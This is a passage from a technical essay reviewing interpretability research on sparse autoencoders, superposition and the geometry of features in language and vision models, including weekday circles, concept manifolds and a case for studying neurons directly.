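The first part penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The sum is the sparsity term, which penalises the SAE for using latents, and $\lambda$ sets the size of this penalty. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) includes the factor $\|d_i\|$ because an SAE could otherwise avoid the sparsity penalty by making its strengths smaller and its directions longer.

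The sparsity term is needed because a dictionary with more directions than dimensions can rebuild the same vector in infinitely many ways. In a layer with two dimensions and three features that almost never occur together, nearly all activation vectors lie on three rays from the origin, one for each feature. A latent that points along a ray can rebuild a vector of length 1 on that ray with a strength of 1. Two latents, one 30 degrees to each side of the ray, can rebuild it too, but each needs a strength of 0.58, and the sparsity term penalizes the larger total of 1.15 more. Training therefore moves the latents onto the rays. If all three features were active on most inputs, the vectors would fill much of the plane, and the sparsity term would do little to identify the feature directions.

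Bricken and colleagues chose the SAE over better algorithms for this kind of problem partly because a stronger method might extract features that the network itself cannot access. An SAE's encoder computes much the same thing as an MLP layer, a weighted sum followed by a nonlinearity, so the two should have a similar ability to separate features. SAEs also scale easily to very large samples.

The loss does not reward latents for being meaningful to people or for affecting the network's output, so researchers can use both properties to test the result.

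### The one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues tested the method on a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained SAEs on eight billion activation vectors, with dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 latents, and examined one with 4,096 latents most closely.

One of these latents responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Setting the latent to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. No single neuron responds specifically to Arabic script, and the neuron whose activity follows the latent most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages. The researchers also trained a second transformer from different random starting weights. Its SAE contained a latent whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with the first one's, so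 the Arabic latent is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

The researchers had picked this example because it was easy to check. To assess typical latents, one of them, Adam Jermyn, rated a sample of latents and neurons without knowing which was which. Many mixed neurons seem to represent one thing if one inspects only the inputs that activate them most, so Jermyn rated each unit using examples from its whole range of activity. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that Jermyn could not even guess what it represented. The median latent scored 12, and the researchers considered any score above 8 quite interpretable.

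A single rater scored only 162 units, but an automated test gave a similar result. Anthropic's model Claude wrote a description of each unit, then used it to predict which tokens the unit makes more likely. Its predictions were right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

The latents might have reflected patterns in the text rather than anything the model had learned. To check this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the model's weights and trained another SAE on the shuffled model's activations. Many of the new SAE's latents responded to single tokens, and the researchers found the others hard to interpret.

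They also replaced the MLP's activations with the SAE's reconstruction to measure how much of the layer's function the latents capture. The 4,096 latents preserved 79% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP provides, and a dictionary of 131,072 preserved 94.5%. These figures include information in the latents that nobody has interpreted, so they are an upper limit on how much of the layer the researchers understood.

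### Claude 3 Sonnet

A one-layer model is too simple to show whether the method works on the systems people use. Templeton and colleagues applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model that Anthropic released in March 2024. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. Some latents were dead, meaning they never became active in a sample of ten million tokens. Dead latents made up 2% of the smallest SAE, 35% of the middle one and 65% of the largest.

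The latents that did work represented more abstract concepts than those of the one-layer model. One responds to errors in code across several programming languages, including misspelled variables, division by zero and invalid inputs, but not to spelling mistakes in English prose. The researchers tested such interpretations with a form of steering in which they fixed a latent at an unusual strength while Sonnet was running.

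| Latent | Strength, relative to its observed maximum | What Sonnet did |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10 times | Described itself as the bridge |
| Errors in code | 3 times | Produced an error message for correct code |
| Errors in code | −5 times | Gave the output that faulty code would have had without its bug |
| Addition | 5 times | Answered 3 for a function that multiplies 1 by 2 |

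The researchers had interpreted these latents only from the inputs that activate them, so the matching effects on behaviour support those interpretations. However, the experiments set the latents to several times the highest values the researchers had observed. They therefore show that a direction can produce a behaviour, but are weaker evidence that Sonnet normally uses it that way.

Ablation at ordinary strengths helps fill this gap. In one prompt, John says he wants to be alone, and Sonnet has to complete a sentence about how John feels. The two latents whose removal most weakened "sad" relative to "happy" represented sadness and a wish to be alone.

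Individual neurons also rarely matched these directions. In a sample of latents from the smallest dictionary, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in any earlier layer.

Even the largest dictionary was far from complete. Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept has its own latent depends mostly on how common it is. Templeton and colleagues estimate that a concept occurring once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with roughly a billion working latents. They add that a concept without its own latent may still be present in the reconstruction. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together specify New York City. A researcher who studied these latents one by one would miss the concept.

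Researchers have since trained SAEs on many other models. In 2025 Google released Gemma Scope 2. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes it as covering the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Gemma Scope 2 also includes transcoders, which approximate what an MLP layer computes.

Comparisons between networks also support single feature directions. If two networks represent the same features but mix them differently in their neurons, they should look more alike after an SAE separates the features. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2026) found that replacing neurons with SAE latents typically raised the measured similarity between vision networks, and between vision networks and brains. However, the interpretability advantage of SAE latents over neurons may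 be smaller than the 2023 ratings suggested. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports only a small gap between SAE latents and the units of a transformer's own MLPs.

### Why recovery might work in general

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues offer a three-step argument for why a network should contain recoverable features at all, which successful examples do not explain. In *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (2026) and the preprint *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025), they argue that training gives a network a linear representation of the features behind its data, that sparse coding can separate those features, and that tests with people can show whether the separation has worked.

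Klindt and colleagues first try to justify the usual assumption that a network's activations $h$ are a linear function of hidden features $x$, written $h = Wx$. They suppose that features such as "elephant" and "pink ball" produce an image through one nonlinear process, and that the network turns the image into $h$ through another. A 2024 theorem by Reizinger and others gives conditions under which the two processes combined are linear: the network is a classifier with a linear final step, its training reaches the lowest possible loss, and the data come from clusters of a particular form. The theorem is an identifiability result because it implies that the activations differ from the true features only by a linear map.

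Klindt and colleagues illustrate this with a vision network. Its activation vectors for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball add up to roughly its vector for a picture of both. In ten such examples, the pattern was statistically significant for activation vectors but not for pixels.

The theorem has a serious limitation, which the paper acknowledges. It assumes the layer has as many dimensions as features, which rules out superposition. It also assumes dense features, and the next step requires sparse ones. So the theorem makes linear representations less surprising, but doesn't prove that they occur in the networks researchers need SAEs for.

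**Sparse coding.** The second step relies on the compressed-sensing result that a width of order $k\log(n/k)$ is enough to recover $k$ active features out of $n$. The largest Sonnet dictionary has roughly 34 million features with 300 active, which gives a width of about 3,500 dimensions, up to a constant factor. Large language models have layers that wide or wider, so recovery is at least plausible.

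Since the feature directions are unknown, sparse coding has to estimate them too. It alternates between finding the best sparse code for each activation vector with the current dictionary and improving the dictionary with the current codes. An SAE saves time by computing each code in a single pass through its encoder instead of searching for it. Klindt and colleagues cite a proof that this shortcut prevents optimal recovery. They also cite experiments in which a more complex encoder recovered more of the code and gave more interpretable results.

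The sparsity term also makes the SAE underestimate a feature's strength, even when the SAE has found the right direction. If a single latent of length 1 points exactly along an activation vector of length $s$, the loss is $(s - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is smallest at $f = s - \lambda/2$. Newer designs, such as gated and JumpReLU SAEs, are meant to correct this underestimate.

Mathematical results on whether SAEs find the right directions are mixed. Shi and colleagues describe a 2025 proof that a variant of the SAE recovers the true features if the activations follow a certain statistical model. Another 2025 proof shows that, in the cases it covers, the best possible SAE recovers the true features only if those features are extremely sparse. Researchers cannot easily check which case a language model resembles, because they don't know its features.

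**Measures of interpretability.** Klindt and colleagues have no list of true features to compare against, so they need an indirect measure of success. They assume that a true feature is easier for people to interpret than a mixture of features. For instance, a unit that responds to elephants should be easier to understand than one that responds to elephants and balls. If so, a rise in the average interpretability of the latents would indicate that they are getting closer to the true features.

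One way to measure this is the word intrusion task, which asks people to find the word that does not belong, such as "elephant" among "one", "two" and "three". Klindt and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment in which people succeeded 57% of the time with the original coordinates of word vectors and 71% after sparse coding. In an earlier experiment, the score rose from 46% to 92%. Klindt and colleagues also point out that the answer can depend on context. Among "apple", "orange" and "android", the intruder is "android" if the topic is fruit and "orange" if it is operating systems.

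This assumption seems to me the weakest part of the argument.

A network may use features for which people have no concept, and these would score badly even if an SAE recovered them accurately. High scores are also inconclusive. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

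### Evidence from model size

The case for recovering features also depends on language models representing features in superposition. Researchers can test this without identifying any features by comparing models of different sizes, since a wider layer should have less interference.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* distinguishes two regimes. In weak superposition, a model represents only the most common features and drops the rest, so its loss depends on how often the dropped features occur. In strong superposition, it represents all of them with some overlap, and its loss falls as $1/m$, where $m$ is the model's width. The predictions differ for language, where the $i$-th most common token has a frequency roughly proportional to $1/i$. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, doubling the width from 1,000 to 2,000 would reduce the loss from dropped features by only 18%, but it would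 halve a loss proportional to $1/m$.

Liu, Liu and Gore compared these predictions with four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They fitted the loss with

$$L = \frac{C}{m^{\alpha}} + L_0$$

where $L_0$ is the part that does not depend on model size, such as the unpredictability of language itself. The fitted exponent $\alpha$ was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted value of 1. Published results for DeepMind's Chinchilla models implied 0.88 ± 0.06. The researchers also examined the language-model head, the final matrix that turns an activation vector into a score for every token. The squared overlaps between its token directions fell roughly as $1/m$ too.

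This is good evidence that tokens share dimensions at the output, but sharing is almost unavoidable when a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has to fit into a few thousand dimensions. Liu, Liu and Gore treated tokens as the features and did not measure the overlaps between more abstract features in the middle layers. The wider models also tend to be deeper, so some of the improvement may come from better processing.

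Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, studied which abilities small models fail to acquire. They trained OLMo language models with 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens. They inserted examples of two artificial tasks into the ordinary training text. The tasks were comparison and modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock), with 100 arbitrary tokens in place of numbers. In the rarest setting, one example appeared in every ten training batches. Only the larger models learned the rare tasks, and they also solved examples they had not seen in training.

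Small models appear to fail because training on ordinary text makes them forget what they have just learned. Huang and colleagues kept the total number of examples the same but inserted them in bursts, up to 100 examples every 100 batches. Models learned the task less well when the gaps between bursts were longer, and larger models retained more between bursts.

The researchers traced this to the gradients, the directions in which training changes the weights. For the neurons most involved in the comparison task, they measured the similarity between the gradient from ordinary text and the gradient from the task, where 0 means no alignment. In the 20-million-parameter model the similarity was 0.10 ± 0.09, so ordinary text often disturbed the weights that the task needed. In the 1-billion-parameter model it was practically zero, at 0.00008 ± 0.02.

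Huang and colleagues call this interference, but it is interference between training updates, which can occur without overlapping feature directions. It does so in their own theoretical model, which represents features only along directions at right angles. Features are ranked by their task's frequency multiplied by their importance within the task, and a model with $m$ dimensions keeps the top $m$. Suppose one task makes up half of the data and another 0.25%, and the importance of each task's $j$-th feature is $1/j^2$. The model then stores 14 features of the common task before the first feature of the rare one. Features of rare tasks are left out only because the model has too few dimensions. The OLMo results therefore show that features compete for limited capacity, which is a condition for superposition to be useful, but they are only indirect evidence that the trained models are in superposition.

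Neither study can establish that single directions are the right units. The $1/m$ prediction depends only on the average squared overlap, so any equally well-spread set of directions would fit the loss just as well, whether or not each direction had its own meaning. Huang and colleagues found a single direction in the first layer that represents the order of the tokens in the comparison task. But they had designed the task and knew what to look for, whereas an SAE has to find features that nobody specified in advance.

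## The case for groups of features

Suppose an SAE reconstructed every activation vector exactly, and each latent had a short, accurate description. In 2024, Jake Mendel argued in Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* that a list of these descriptions would still leave out part of what the layer represents. Mendel imagines giving the list to someone who has to build an equally useful layer without knowing where each feature direction points. If features overlap only because the layer has too few dimensions, any set of nearly perpendicular directions should work. Mendel expects the copy to be less useful, because the placement of the directions contains information that the rest of the network can use.

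Researchers who study groups of features think a list of separate directions leaves out how those directions are arranged. Rotating a space without a privileged basis changes nothing, so the important facts about a direction are its angles to the others, which researchers can't measure by studying it alone.

### Incidental and structural interference

*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer et al., 2026) distinguishes two reasons features may share dimensions. In incidental interference, unrelated features share dimensions because they rarely occur together. "Marine biology" and "abstract algebra" could overlap for this reason, and a researcher would lose nothing by separating them. In structural interference, related features share a subspace because their relations matter. The days of the week may share one because the network has to represent their order, which would be lost if they were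 separated into seven unrelated directions.

Ivanov and colleagues illustrate structural interference with five invented features in three dimensions. The directions for rock, paper and scissors form an equilateral triangle in a plane. Those for heads and tails point in opposite directions along the third axis:

$$W = \begin{bmatrix} \tfrac{1}{2} & \tfrac{1}{2} & -1 & 0 & 0 \\ \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2} & -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2} & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 & -1 \end{bmatrix}$$

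The columns stand for rock, paper, scissors, heads and tails. Any two of rock, paper and scissors overlap by $-1/2$, heads and tails overlap by $-1$, and vectors from different games don't overlap. A perfect SAE would return the five vectors without indicating that they belong to two games.

We could look for the games in $W^\top W$, the table of overlaps between features, but its layout depends on the order of the features. An SAE lists its latents in an arbitrary order. If that order happened to be rock, heads, paper, tails, scissors, the table would be

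$$\begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 & -\tfrac12 & 0 & -\tfrac12 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & -1 & 0 \\ -\tfrac12 & 0 & 1 & 0 & -\tfrac12 \\ 0 & -1 & 0 & 1 & 0 \\ -\tfrac12 & 0 & -\tfrac12 & 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

With five features we can still find the groups by eye, but with a million nobody could. Ivanov and colleagues therefore use the frame operator, which has one row and column per dimension instead of one per feature:

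$$F = WW^\top = \sum_i w_i w_i^\top = \begin{bmatrix} \tfrac32 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & \tfrac32 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 2 \end{bmatrix}$$

$F$ is a sum over features, so it doesn't depend on their order. For any unit vector $u$, $u^\top F u$ is the total squared overlap of all the features with $u$. This total is 3/2 for every direction in the plane of the hand game and 2 along the axis of the coin, so the eigenvalues of $F$ are 3/2, 3/2 and 2. We can find out which group a feature belongs to by multiplying it by $F$, which lengthens rock, paper and scissors by a factor of 3/2 and heads and tails by a factor of 2, without changing their directions.

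The eigenvalues also give each feature's dimensionality $D_i$, the share of a dimension it occupies. The denominator in the definition of $D_i$ equals $w_i^\top F w_i$. If $F$ multiplies $w_i$ by $\lambda$, this is $\lambda\|w_i\|^2$, and so

$$D_i = \frac{\|w_i\|^4}{\lambda\,\|w_i\|^2} = \frac{\|w_i\|^2}{\lambda}$$

Rock, paper and scissors each have a dimensionality of 2/3, and heads and tails each have 1/2. The five values add up to 3, so the features fill the space exactly.

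The frame operator $F$ doesn't capture the whole arrangement. If we add a second coin on a fourth axis, its eigenvalue is also 2, so we cannot separate the two coins using $F$ alone. $F$ also doesn't depend on which feature has which direction. Seven weekdays evenly spaced around a circle give the same $F$ in calendar order as in any shuffled order, so $F$ loses the same information that a list of directions is supposed to lose. Ivanov and colleagues therefore go back to the overlaps between a group's members to identify its shape.

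In the example, every feature lies in a single eigenspace of $F$, meaning a set of directions that $F$ stretches by the same factor. Ivanov and colleagues prove that this must happen whenever the features' dimensionalities add up to the number of dimensions, $m$. Features with different eigenvalues are then at right angles, so they cannot interfere. The researchers trained the 2022 toy model 3,200 times with 1,024 features and between 16 and 512 dimensions, and the sum of the dimensionalities was always close to $m$. It fell slightly short for the sparsest features, a few of which spread over several eigenspaces.

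They have not shown that language models meet this condition, and meeting it would not guarantee separate groups. If the features spread evenly over the whole space, $F$ stretches every direction by the same amount and shows only one group. The toy models with 10,000 features, whose overlaps resemble those of random directions, come close to this case.

### When interference helps

A network might place related features near each other because they tend to occur together. Elhage and colleagues saw this with three pairs of artificial features, where both members of a pair were always active together. The model arranged the features in a hexagon with the members of each pair side by side when the features were very sparse, and merged each pair into a single direction when they were denser.

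*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) repeats the experiment with correlations from real text. Each input records which of 10,000 common words appear in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs of Wikipedia. The researchers know the features in advance, because each feature is a word, but they did not choose how often words appear together.

They found that interference can improve a reading. Suppose two words always appear together, and the model gives both the same direction with length $1/\sqrt{2}$. Their overlap is 1/2. When both are present, the reading for the first word is

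$$\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1 = 1$$

which is correct, although half of it is interference from the second word. The pair needs only one dimension, and the squared lengths of its directions add up to 1 instead of the 2 that separate directions would need. This makes the solution attractive when the layer is narrow, or when training includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The cost appears when one word occurs without the other, since both then read 0.5.

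For example, the trained model barely reconstructs the word "Beatles" when it is the only word in the input. In real passages, however, the model explains more than half of the word's variance, because related words such as the band members' surnames add to the reading. The other words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the test passages that contained "Beatles". A negative bias and the ReLU suppress false readings when the related words appear without "Beatles". A researcher who tested this feature alone would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent it.

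Not every feature benefits in this way. In a model with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words, but another 4,073 needed a nonlinear decoder, as in the older account of superposition. How a model arranges features also depends on the width of the layer. Prieto and colleagues trained models on 12 artificial features with cyclic correlations. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU model arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, it used antipodal pairs, and with twelve, it gave each feature its own dimension.

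Correlations also make the arrangement of features more predictable. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compares the angles between the same pairs of class directions across ten models trained for each type of correlation. With 30 uncorrelated classes in 10 dimensions, the average similarity between models was 0.17. It rose to 0.88 when correlations linked all the classes. The angles therefore reflect something about the data when features are correlated, and are largely accidental otherwise.

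*Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) makes a bolder proposal, that overlaps encode how features combine. For example, "surprise" leads to joy with "birthday" and to anxiety with "diagnosis". Claflin trained an SAE on the language model OpenLLaMA-3B and added a component that predicts the SAE's errors from combinations of its latents. This reduced the error by 23%, but 95.5% of the correction came from the component's linear part, which a larger SAE might have learned. Claflin also set one of the combined features to unusual strengths and found that its effect on formal and casual words depended on how emotional the words were ($p = 0.027$). This is weak evidence for the general claim, because Claflin chose the feature from 7,500 for its sensitivity to the same distinctions.

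### Weekdays and months in a circle

The best-known feature groups in language models are the days of the week and the months of the year. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need more than one dimension. They call such a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that vary independently or that are never active together. The latitude and longitude of a place could be two independent features, so a map position may be reducible. By contrast, if a point lies on a circle, with coordinates $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other, however we rotate the axes.

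Engels and colleagues used SAEs to find candidates. An SAE could represent a circle with a few latents active together, but the sparsity penalty favours many latents that each cover a small part of it. Neighbouring latents then point in similar directions, so the researchers grouped latents by the similarity of their directions. They rebuilt the activation vectors from one group at a time and examined the result along its principal components, which are perpendicular directions, each chosen to capture as much of the remaining variation as possible.

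In GPT-2, one group of features represented the days of the week on a circle in calendar order. Other groups did the same for the months and for the years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B also had circles for days of the week and months. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the day, month and year groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on the researchers' measures of irreducibility. The researchers found few other interpretable groups, and could not tell whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

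Mendel thinks the important finding is that the days of the week appear in calendar order around a circle. Superposition alone would not explain why Tuesday falls between Monday and Wednesday. Seven points can go around a circle in 360 orders, ignoring rotations and reflections, so calendar order is unlikely to be an accident. Mendel adds that two-dimensional maps of SAE latents show similar meanings close together, though the maps should look random if placement didn't matter. Researchers may have noticed circles first only because they are easy to draw, and richer arrangements may be common.

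Mendel considers three possible outcomes: each arrangement may need its own explanation, a general theory of arrangement may supplement superposition, or a new theory may replace superposition. To show how replacement could work, Mendel imagines a space in which the distance between two sentences measures how much their meanings differ. Sentences about boats would form a cluster, and so would sentences about blue things. A method that looks for clusters would find them, even though the space is organised by distance. SAEs might similarly succeed without finding the units that the network computes with.

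Prieto and colleagues offer a less radical explanation of the circles. In Wikipedia, January appears more often with December and February than with August. The principal components of the word records place the twelve months in a circle even without a network. The toy model learned the same circle, and a linear decoder recovered the months from it, explaining 98% of their variance. Superposition together with correlations is therefore enough to produce the calendar order. Mendel had allowed for this possibility, but doubted that a huge table of correlations would count as an explanation people can understand.

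### Curved features spread over many latents

Many properties, such as temperature, age and colour, vary continuously. A network may represent such a property along a curve or curved surface, called a manifold. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found such shapes in Llama-3.1-8B and examined how an SAE represents them. Ideally, a small group of latents would span the space that contains the curve, and the same latents would be active at every point along it. An SAE can instead tile the curve, with each latent covering a short stretch.

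In practice, the SAEs mixed the two, which Bhalla and colleagues call dilution. Many redundant latents respond to each point, some to a narrow stretch and others to a wide one. The researchers reproduced this with artificial curves in 128 dimensions and an SAE with 512 latents. A compact group captured each curve best when about four latents were active per input. When more were active, the latents became redundant and less specific.

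Inspecting one latent would then give a misleading picture of the feature. Changing one is also a poor way to move along a curve. Suppose we start at a point on a circle of radius 1 and add the vector for the point a quarter turn away. The result has length 1.41 and lies outside the circle, because we added the new position without removing the old one. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this is why steering with single latents often works badly. When they moved activations from the average for one value to the average for another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's output changed smoothly.

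Their method for finding these groups relies on which latents are active together. Latents that tile a curve may point in different directions, and latents for distant stretches are never active together. Bhalla and colleagues therefore fitted an Ising model, a physics model of elements that can be on or off, to estimate how strongly each pair of latents attracts or repels. Grouping latents by both attraction and repulsion recovered the artificial curves without labels. It also found groups in the language model that they had not searched for.

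When Claude 3.5 Haiku writes fixed-width text, it has to decide where to break lines, although it receives tokens rather than an image of the page. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model represents the number of characters so far as a position on a curve, which a family of SAE latents divides into stretches. Attention modules then transform such curves to predict the line break. The researchers tested this account with interventions.

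Gurnee and colleagues compare the latents to place cells, neurons that fire mainly when an animal is in a particular location. Neuroscientists call this a population code, because the cells together represent a position that no single cell specifies. If a cell responds most strongly at one value and less on either side, a medium response fits two values, and only a second cell with a different peak can tell them apart. Many neurons also show mixed selectivity, meaning they respond to combinations of variables. Such a neuron is hard to interpret alone, even when the population separates the variables well. Bhalla and colleagues apply both ideas to SAE latents. The analogy makes groups a plausible unit of study, but it doesn't show which groups a language model uses.

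Vision networks provide more direct evidence against studying neurons one at a time. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) compared neurons with principal components in AlexNet, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Each component can draw on many neurons. The most important components explained the network more completely than the most important neurons on two measures, and participants in a user study found the components easier to interpret. The components also strongly affected the network's behavior.

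This is a good reason to study neurons jointly, but a weaker reason to study groups of features. Each principal component is a single direction, and because the components are at right angles to each other, they cannot separate features in superposition.

### Whether the network uses the arrangement

The main objection to studying groups is that an arrangement can describe the activations well without playing any part in the computation. Shi and colleagues argue that, for features in general, a good description in words doesn't show that the network uses the feature, and that a strong claim requires changing the feature and measuring what happens. For example, GPT-2 has clear circles for weekdays and months, but when Engels and colleagues asked it questions such as what day is two days from Monday, it answered only 8 of 49 correctly for weekdays and 10 of 144 for months.

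Unlike Mendel or Ivanov and colleagues, Prieto and colleagues ran experiments that could answer this objection, but only in small networks with tasks that call for a particular arrangement. One network's task was to give the direction from one American city to another. The network learned a map of the cities, and correlations could not explain this arrangement because no pair of cities appeared more than once. Prieto and colleagues say that the map encodes values, the two coordinates of each city, rather than just the presence of a word. Keeping only these coordinates and setting the rest of the space to its average reduced accuracy from 98% to 93%. Removing the coordinates reduced it to 22%.

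The network clearly uses the map, but how strongly this supports studying groups of features depends on how one counts features. A linear probe can read each coordinate along a single direction, so two directions describe the whole map. A list with a separate direction for each of the 1,000 cities would not show this.

Engels and colleagues tested larger models that can do calendar arithmetic. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions and 125 of the 144 month questions, and Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 and 143. The researchers took the activation vector at a weekday's name, such as "Monday", and found the plane in which the weekdays form a circle. They moved the vector to another day's point in that plane and replaced everything outside the plane with its average over all the prompts. Then they measured how far the model's preference shifted towards the answer for the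 new day.

In the early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the entire vector with one from a prompt about the other day. A plane found from a group of SAE latents was nearly as effective as one fitted directly to the weekdays. So these models use a two-dimensional group to identify the day. But the test doesn't show that the order of the days matters, because later layers could also identify the day from seven distinct points in a shuffled order.

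If the circle represents time, points between Monday and Tuesday should represent times between those days. Engels and colleagues found a hint of this in Mistral 7B, where "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but they were small. Adding a clock time moved a day's position by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as much.

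Gupta and colleagues then tested whether the model uses these shifts. They gave it sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation at "Wednesday" up to halfway towards a neighbouring day. This changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A change of the same size along a direction outside the circle moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, so the model represents the time of day mostly outside the circle.

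When a sentence made it unclear which of two days it meant, the activation moved towards the centre of the circle but stayed near the angle of one day, rather than shifting to an angle between the two. Small changes to the activation near a weekday had little effect on later layers, while changes between weekdays had more. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle.

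The finding also qualifies earlier reports of smooth steering. Moving around the circle changed the model's output smoothly only when done close to the output. At the second layer, the same movement changed it in steps. Weekdays are discrete, though, so the result may not apply to continuous properties such as colour. The group itself was stable in ordinary web text, where the preceding words shifted all seven days together and largely preserved their arrangement.

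The strongest evidence for the objection comes from how Llama-3.1-8B adds months. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that, to work out six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, as it would in an ordinary sum, and later converts 14 to February. It doesn't move halfway round a circle of months, which would be the natural way to use the circle.

They showed this by taking the part of an activation vector that holds the result in one prompt and copying it into another prompt. Copying it from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer February. Copying it from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum made the model answer 14, or sometimes 114. Across such tests, the model gave the expected number, or that number plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and it never answered with a month. The activations for 9 and 21 also differed,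 although both numbers stand for September and would be the same point on a circle of twelve months. At the position where the model gives its answer, the circle of months became reliably visible only four or more layers after the addition.

This is consistent with the intervention by Engels and colleagues, because the model can use the circle to identify the month in the question even if it then adds in another way. But it does show that a network can use the information in a group of features without the group's shape determining the computation. The result covers only one model and only questions about counting forwards.

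Feucht and colleagues also found groups that do take part in the addition. Llama represents the sum on several other circles, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. Each circle gives the remainder when the sum is divided by that circle's period. The researchers traced the addition mainly to 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP neurons. Setting these to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while setting all the layer's other MLP neurons to zero reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into clusters, one for each period. Each neuron in a cluster adds a vector to the circle for that period. The vector's length depends on how active the neuron is, and the vectors' total points to the remainder.

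## The case for neurons

Feucht and colleagues traced most of Llama's addition to 28 neurons and identified what each cluster contributed. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that interpretable neurons like these are typical. Cammarata had helped write *Zoom In*, the 2020 article that introduced superposition with the example of cars and dogs. Cammarata now thinks the field misread that evidence, and that researchers can study a network's own neurons directly instead of training an SAE to replace them. Earlier that year, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents.

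The disagreement is about why one neuron responds to several things. If a layer packs unrelated features together because they rarely interfere, many other groupings would have worked about as well. Knowing that a neuron responds to cats then wouldn't help predict what else it responds to, and a researcher would have to separate the features before learning anything from them. If a neuron responds to several things because they are related, the grouping reflects what the network has learned, and separating them loses that information.

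### The first examples, reread

Olah and colleagues thought the 2020 circuit showed InceptionV1 storing its car feature among dog neurons for later layers to read back out. Cammarata now rejects this interpretation because nothing in the later layers reads that combination. The circuit was the researchers' only example of its kind, and Cammarata knows of no other published example.

According to *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an account of the essay on the Chinese technology site 雷峰网, Cammarata's team traced the circuit with gradients and ablations and concluded that the supposed dog neurons instead detect whether an object faces the camera and looks symmetrical. Later layers use this information to recognise both cars and dogs. Dogs had dominated the pictures optimised to excite these neurons because the training photographs include far more dogs than cars.

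The two readings make different predictions. If the neurons store "car", a car seen from the side should activate them too, and some later neuron should combine their activations to recover "car". If they detect frontal symmetry, a car seen from the side should leave them mostly inactive, while an owl or a bus seen from the front should activate them.

Cammarata proposes that the neuron that responds to cat faces and car fronts detects a V shape. According to 雷峰网, the things that activate it include the pointed face of a fox, flames, the nose of a car and the jets of water from a fireboat. Round faces, balls and wheels have the opposite effect. The optimised pictures from 2020 seemed to rule out a shared shape, because they contained whiskers and fur as well as bodywork. Cammarata attributes this to the method, because ImageNet has so many cats and dogs that an optimiser that maximises the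 neuron's response tends to mix in parts of them. For the new pictures, the team kept the optimiser close to the way real photographs activate the neuron.

A V shape would explain both foxes and cars, but Olah and colleagues also listed cat legs as a trigger, and legs are not obviously V-shaped. A fair test would use V shapes that weren't used to form the hypothesis, and photos of cats and cars with no visible V.

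### InceptionV1 with a newer architecture

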